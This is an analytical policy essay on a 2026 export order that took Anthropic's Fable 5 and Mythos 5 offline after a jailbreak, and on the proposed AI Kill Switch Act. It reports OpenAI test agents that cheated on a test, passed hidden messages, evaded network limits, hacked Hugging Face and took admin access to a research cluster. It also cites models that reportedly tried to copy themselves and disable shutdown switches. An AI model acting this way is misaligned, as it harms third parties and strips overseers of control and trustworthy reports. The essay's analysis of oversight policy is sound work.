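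A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been available. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and it was still online that evening.

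Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied until further notice and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

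Anthropic cut off all customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), shows the model answering at 9:57 p.m. and returning an error at 9:59. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

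### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

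To issue the order under these provisions, the department had to treat the models as technology it could control, and treat letting somebody use a model as an export. It also had to find a risk that the models would be diverted to hostile military intelligence, and decide that this risk justified requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even Biden's AI Diffusion Rule covered models' weights, not the models. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick does not identify that item in his letter.

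The department's past advice contradicts the idea that remote use is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a foreigner who uses software over the internet, without receiving the code or the technology behind it, has not received an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website at the end of June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing controls don't cover remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

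The government could reply that if a model writes working attack code for somebody in another country, that code does cross the border. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been aiming at such dangerous outputs, not claiming authority over AI models in general. But then it would have made more sense to control those outputs than to require a licence even for a foreigner's harmless uses, such as planning a holiday.

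The finding about military intelligence is easier to defend. The law firm accepts that it has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm objects that the regulation concerns particular countries, and that nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Just Security similarly notes that earlier is-informed letters typically required chip firms to get a licence to deal with particular customers in China.

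A ban limited to China would not have worked, as officials might argue, because a Chinese agent can open an account in London. But the agent could also use an account in an American's name, which an export control can hardly prevent.

On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The signatories came from both parties and included Jay Obernolte, who had co-written the House preemption draft, and Ted Lieu. They asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as section 4817 requires it to do before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

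Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Besides the doubts about export law, he raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The objection about remote access seems the most serious, because the department would have to explain why its own published opinions were wrong or did not apply.

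### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government published very little about its reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence but did not explain why these models posed it, and his department declined to comment to Bloomberg. The public had to rely on Sacks's posts and anonymous officials. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Officials also told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model.

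Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But Semafor did not know what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company, as Nolan recounts.

Anthropic argued from the first night that the finding was narrow. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In tests Anthropic had run by 30 June, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

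The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its first statement also left out the exploit code, which it acknowledged only in the later account. But other people can use the models it named and could have contradicted its findings. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

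On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But officials still had reason to worry that someone else would get further. Fable 5 had the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using it. Outsiders had got past those safeguards within three days, even if only in a minor way. Anthropic itself said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that someone would probably find one eventually.

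Its complaint about the process is harder to answer, because the company had received only spoken evidence of the jailbreak and a letter without specifics. It could not easily show that officials were mistaken or know what would satisfy them. It wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

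### The effect on allies

The order applied worldwide, so it hurt people whom the administration had no reason to suspect. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney said the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers.

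In the Financial Times article *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aims. She said the order stopped allies from using the technology just when they were supposed to be strengthening their cyber defences with it.

The order also undercut Trump's policy of selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised his administration on AI, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's readiness to remove the best models from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" had made its export programme irrelevant. A foreign bank choosing between an American service and open weights from China now had a reason to prefer the weights, because the US government could not switch them off.

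### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. *The Trump Administration Is Lifting Its Export Controls on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Lowell, 2026) reports that the company also changed its approach. Tom Brown, a co-founder whom officials preferred to Amodei, took his place in meetings. The company stopped arguing about whether anyone can prevent all jailbreaks and promised to reduce their number.

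The government first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements.

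The model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the technology, since it could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after almost 19 days offline. In a letter that Lowell quotes, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

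Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to the company, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that even of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model.

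The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not show how well the classifier would stop others. Anthropic repeated that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The improvement also inconvenienced ordinary users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

For future launches, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to lend staff to help test them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these promises go beyond the voluntary order of 2 June.

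The company is also drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the finding justified a recall.

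### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

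The order directly covered Legion's employees in Canada. Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic decided to shut off everyone, so the government could argue it had not caused that part of the harm. Legion could reply that the shutdown was the predictable result of an order that took effect immediately.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling was publicly known by early December 2026. Courts usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the challenged order, although they sometimes continue if the government could easily do the same thing again. Until a court decides whether the government can legally control remote access to a model, the Commerce Department can claim that power again.

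### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

Many people suspected that the order was punishment, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since the winter. From late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

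The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same day. The designation was formally issued on 3 March, which is why some news reports date it to February and others to March.

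The court ruled on 27 August that these actions violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. It also found that the government had not given Anthropic a fair process beforehand and that Hegseth had misused the statute on supply chain risks. The government had mainly argued that Anthropic might use a back door to interfere with its models after the military installed them, but by the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access.

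Officials had treated a developer's supposed ability to reach into a military system as a threat to the country only weeks before Trump agreed on television that some AI agents should have a kill switch. The two positions are compatible if the government, rather than the developer, holds the switch.

In September, however, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The decision did not overturn the August ruling, because it came in a separate case and the court does not hear appeals from California.

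Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted in June. The retaliation ruling shows that senior officials had been willing to punish Anthropic three months earlier. Sacks had called the company "woke". The government also restricted only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic said rival products could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. On the first night, Ball wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

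A fair amount of evidence also counts against a vendetta. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had passed the level Mythos set, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration also lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be odd if it had meant to hurt Anthropic.

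Anthropic had also given officials a reason to take the danger seriously. According to Kahn, the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps advertising its product as a "munition" should expect a government to eventually believe it. The earlier feud probably made officials quicker to see Anthropic's objections as arrogance, and made the company slower to trust them. There is no good public evidence that the feud was the reason for the order, and Sacks denied that it was.

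### What Trump said about the order

Trump did not sign the letter, but he seems to have supported it. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that he agreed with the warning about Fable 5 before his team imposed the controls. Holland (2026) reports in *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’* that he met Amodei and other executives at the G7 summit in France on 17 June and told reporters that the negotiations were "going fine".

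In the interview in which he said Anthropic had been a national security threat "a week ago, maybe", Trump also said the company had responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability", and that "people get put in prison immediately for that" (Axios, 2026). He said "a competitor and a part owner", meaning Amazon, had "turned Anthropic in". Asked about the Defense Production Act, he said he had "the power to use a lot of things" but was not sure he needed to.

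He also said he didn't want to shut Anthropic down, because the United States was beating China in AI. "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it," he added. This is fairly close in spirit to his April answer, and he again put the benefits first. But "the bad" could mean a flaw, a user or a company.

### Whether it worked as a kill switch

For Fable 5's users, the order had the same effect as a kill switch. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. At 1 p.m., officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down, but the company did so only once it faced a binding order and criminal penalties.

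The government did not order a complete shutdown and may not have intended one. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5, including an American criminal using it against an American bank, which is much the same danger that Bartiromo had described to Trump. A developer that verifies its customers' nationality in advance could keep serving Americans after a similar letter, so these orders may become less effective at shutting a model down the more often the government uses them.

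The order also did not require Anthropic to stop running the models. Its American employees could legally have kept using both, and the weights stayed on its servers. An order that applied only to foreigners would have done little about an accident like the one at OpenAI in July, when agents escaped during an internal test. The shutdown also came about nine hours after the government's call. That delay hardly mattered for a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, but an attack on a power grid could be over in that time.

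The letter contained no test for when officials may stop a model, and no standard for restarting one. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it got its models back by negotiating with the people who had restricted them. A court might eventually have ruled in its favour, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly leave its best products offline while it waited. Bove describes the risk of the government switching off its models again as a threat to that sale.

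A law could fix some of this by defining the danger, covering American users and setting a deadline for appeals. The kill-switch bill that Lieu introduced in July cites the episode. Officials attributed Lutnick's order to Amazon's report and Anthropic's response to it. None of them is on record linking the order to Trump's Fox Business remark.

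## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. It would also require large AI companies to keep the technical means to carry out such an order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. An order under the bill could cut off Americans as well as foreigners, whereas the export letter that took Fable 5 offline restricted only foreigners' use.

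The details are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a 15-page draft that Lieu's office published. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports the same thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties for the bill as introduced.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on a company that runs such a system, or a product built on one, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the total. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

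The bill covers products built on a large system, so a firm that sells an agent running on another company's model could also have duties. That firm could cut off its own customers but could not stop the model on the developer's servers.

The revenue test is awkward for new models because the $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If officials applied the test to each model separately, the bill would exempt a company's newest and most capable system for months after its launch. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large AI systems.

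The Department of Homeland Security could settle the point when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to include companies whose work could advance hacking or weapons. It would also have to consider how companies make their models' weights available.

That last factor matters because, as Lieu told CNBC, the bill as written does not cover open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out later adding them to an "alert system", which could at least warn people to repair their defences.

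### What companies would have to be able to do

The department would write the rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its civilian cybersecurity body, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to require each company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model no longer produces answers or actions for anyone;
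- end all users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown could include switching off hardware or halting further training. Shutting the system down or stopping inference would prevent a company's own employees from using the model, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do.

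CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the rate at which a model answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The draft calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which resembles the title of the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues that ranked similar steps. But CISA only has to consider the framework, so it could write a rule requiring only the four basic capabilities.

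Companies would have no duty to build anything until CISA issued its rule, which it would have 90 days to do. That is very little time, and the Commerce Department missed its own 90-day deadline to list "onerous" state AI laws. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to comply with the rule three months before they received guidance on how to do it.

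### When the government could order a stop

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
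- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft's examples of lost control are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum amount of harm.

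These events don't count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Researchers stage situations in which a model might resist shutdown, and a company that had to report every failure to the government would have a reason to run fewer of these tests.

The sponsors have described the power as broader than it is. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they say the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft requires that an incident has already happened, so a test showing that a new model could break into well-defended banks would not be enough.

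Lieu also overstated how gradual the response would be. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) described the bill as "Restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The draft requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but it would not require the Secretary to try a milder step first.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, with an on-site inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights would make the shutdown reversible and give investigators something to examine.

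### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The press release cites two incidents as reasons for the bill: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and an attack by OpenAI's models on another AI company in July. The attack began with ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, and agents could install software only through an internal service.

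Agents had already begun misusing that service in May, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left one another messages on it and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the managers handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was and let testing resume after rebuilding the service. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

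Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some agents looked for solutions elsewhere, found leaked passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

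The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already gotten the answer by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company began stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the link the next day. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

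OpenAI was therefore able to stop its agents, and it began doing so on the day of the alert. It had not known during the previous eleven days that it needed to. A legal duty to maintain a kill switch would not have shortened that delay, although better monitoring might have.

### Whether the OpenAI incident would count

The sponsors said their bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The exclusion for testing makes this doubtful in OpenAI's case. In its first account, OpenAI said the incident happened "during an internal evaluation", and a company that wanted to avoid an order could use the same description. Broadband Breakfast pointed out this gap in November.

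The government could answer that the exclusion covers only what happens inside a test, and the break-in happened on another company's live servers. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. However, it does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that this phrase covers whatever its models do while a test is running. The government's reading seems better, because nobody would normally describe an uninvited attack on Hugging Face as part of the test. But the question is open enough for a company to take to court, and an emergency law should make clear whether it covers its central example.

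A second difficulty is that a loss-of-control scenario requires an unintended goal, and the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. As Lieu put it, the model "was just trying to finish its homework." This became easier to resolve in August, when OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group, which nobody had intended. The agents also got around limits on their internet access, which resembles the draft's example of a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission.

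The bill is also unclear on whether it covers models a company has never released. A company has duties only if it offers a large system to others. But the bill defines a large system only by its development cost, so a company that qualified through its public products might have to include its internal models. The press release refers to "deployed" models, which suggests the sponsors were thinking mainly of public ones.

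The bill may apply more clearly to the events of May than to the attack. Agents were getting round their restrictions during training, which is not clearly "structured testing". If the bill covered the research model, and if the internal team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report to the government by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A warning might have led somebody to ask what else the agents could reach, so the reporting duty could have been more useful here than the kill switch.

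By early August, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed that their models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, as CNBC noted in its report on Lieu's interview. Congress could fix the bill's wording fairly easily by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer, before it began training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. Because this duty began before there was a product, it could not have depended on a product earning $500 million, and it could have covered an internal research model from the start. SB 1047 left the decision to shut down mainly to the developer, however, and had no equivalent of the emergency order in H.R. 9917. Neither bill would have made a company responsible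 for stopping copies that it did not control.

### Whether the Fable 5 jailbreak would count

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably not have been a covered incident. There is no public evidence that it led to any deaths or to $100 million in damage. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors.

Officials could have tried to call it a loss of control by arguing that Anthropic did not intend its model to help hackers, and that the model had disobeyed the company in a "high-stakes context". But a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asked rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Fable 5's main protection against such requests was a separate filter, so the failure was partly the filter's. Amazon's researchers were also looking for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which is close to the draft's definition of red-teaming.

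The bill therefore deals poorly with the danger Bartiromo described to Trump, of criminals using AI to hack into banks. The Secretary could act if the criminals caused $100 million in losses, because the developer would not have intended those losses. Before then, the company would need to be able to suspend an account the Secretary had identified as a risk, but the draft does not clearly let the Secretary order the suspension before an incident.

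In his op-ed, Lieu responded to people who think the government already has the tools it needs. He wrote that the Commerce Department had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". He was largely right, although officials found a middle course two weeks later when they let approved organisations use Mythos 5. But under the bill's own definitions, Homeland Security probably could not have acted against Fable 5 at all. The bill would also leave export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter after the next jailbreak.

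### Appeals and penalties

A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, but would have to file within 60 days.

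Anthropic had no such process in June. If the Commerce Department's letter had followed the bill's procedure, the company could have demanded reconsideration that night and had an answer, or a deemed refusal, by 17 June. It would also have had a clear route to a particular court. But the draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no expiry date for orders and no test for when a model may go back online, so a company might still have to negotiate to get an order lifted.

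A company that broke the rules, for example by failing to maintain the required capabilities, would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an order for 18 full days, as long as Fable 5 was offline, could owe up to $360 million. After 25 days, the maximum would reach $500 million, the annual revenue at which the bill begins to apply.

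That would be ruinous for a company just above the threshold, but a larger one could treat it as a business expense. If a company takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from a system, or $20 million a day, switching the whole system off could cost it more in lost sales each day than the largest possible fine. Contracts, publicity and fear of worse treatment would still discourage defiance. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could presumably order the company to comply.

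The Secretary could fine a company only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider good faith, past violations and whether the company had reported the problem itself. A violation caused by a "technical defect" would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency might be able to rely on this exception, even though the bill is meant to prevent such failures.

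### Support for the bill

Several AI safety advocacy groups endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared control systems to brakes and predicted that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the controls, and the law would matter most for those that delay. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill but said it would take more work to address the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

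The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The press release does not give the question's wording, the sample size or the date. Even at face value, the result supports only half of the bill. In his op-ed, Lieu described it as support for making AI companies "maintain this capability", and people can want that without wanting a government official to be able to use it.

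Lieu's better analogy for the government's role was a product recall. The Food and Drug Administration can order contaminated food off the shelves, and road safety officials can recall defective cars. The comparison shows that the power to withdraw a commercial product is familiar in American law. It is less helpful on speed and scale, because owners can usually keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, while an AI shutdown could stop thousands of businesses at once.

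### Objections and replies

Businesses that build on these models might suffer most from a sudden stop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 had already shown it was realistic. The bill addresses it only in part. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require a plan for moving services to an older model. Users would get a warning where practicable, though not necessarily before the model was shut off. The draft offers users no compensation and gives only the company that received the order an express right of appeal.

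Critics on the right worried more about political misuse. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warned in its headline that the government could shut down AI technology "on a Whim". The draft limits that discretion by requiring the Secretary to find that an incident has occurred, report to Congress and defend the decision in court.

Still, the definitions would give a hostile official wide discretion. A model that ignores an instruction in a "high-stakes context" could count as out of control even if nobody was hurt, and models disobey instructions fairly often. The two officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president and have no veto. The risk of abuse is real, because a federal court found in August that senior officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. Requiring a minimum level of harm or imminent danger for all four kinds of incident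 would reduce that risk.

Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. Under the draft, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. There are good reasons to protect details of a model's weaknesses, but the draft does not require the Secretary to publish even a summary of the reasons for an order.

The technical objection is that a capable model may not stay switched off. Semafor noted that models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited similar findings in arguing for the bill, and the draft treats sabotage and concealment as grounds for an order. Those grounds help officials act but do not ensure that a shutdown works, because a developer could fully comply with an order while a copy of its model kept running elsewhere.

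In the OpenAI incident, the agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. The software around a model can stop it only if the model has not taken control of that software. A useful rule would therefore require companies to keep shutdown controls on separate systems and test them regularly. The draft requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" and leaves such details to CISA.

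The other common complaint about AI rules is that they slow development. Lieu told CNBC that the bill does not affect how companies build their models and compared it to crash testing for cars. The comparison is odd, since crash tests come before a sale and the emergency order would come after an accident. But his main point is sound, because a company could train and release a model without asking permission, and the cost of keeping a shutdown mechanism would be small for a firm that had spent $100 million on computing. Moran, whose party generally favours lighter regulation, also said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should."

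### Where the bill came from

The sponsors cannot have started writing the bill because of the Hugging Face attack, though many accounts presented it as a response. The draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. The file also carries a date of 25 June, before the attack began. The attack did give the sponsors a vivid example and a good moment to introduce the bill, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

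The June order is a much better candidate. The earlier file date falls 13 days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic and a week after Lieu and three colleagues sent the department questions about the letter. The press release says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Lieu also cited the White House's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In late June, Moran introduced a related bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

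There is no sign that Trump's remark influenced the Act. The draft, the press release and Lieu's op-ed do not mention it. This is a little surprising, because Lieu, a Democrat, needs Republican votes, and Trump had agreed that there should be a kill switch. The Future of Life Institute, which had called Trump "exactly right" in April, did not mention him in its endorsement either. The shared phrase "kill switch" is weak evidence of a link, since people had used it about AI for years.

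The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported, as Politico noted, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. He was responding to foreign governments' alarm after the June restrictions and did not take a position on H.R. 9917. The bill would make the diplomats' job harder by giving a cabinet official a lawful way to turn off models that foreigners rely on, although it would also spell out the grounds for doing so.

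### The bill's progress in Congress

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. He called it "a common sense idea" that "can be done in a lame duck session", according to Broadband Breakfast.

In mid-September, the Associated Press asked members of Congress about AI legislation and found that neither party expected any to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." His remark came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself had called a "warning shot".

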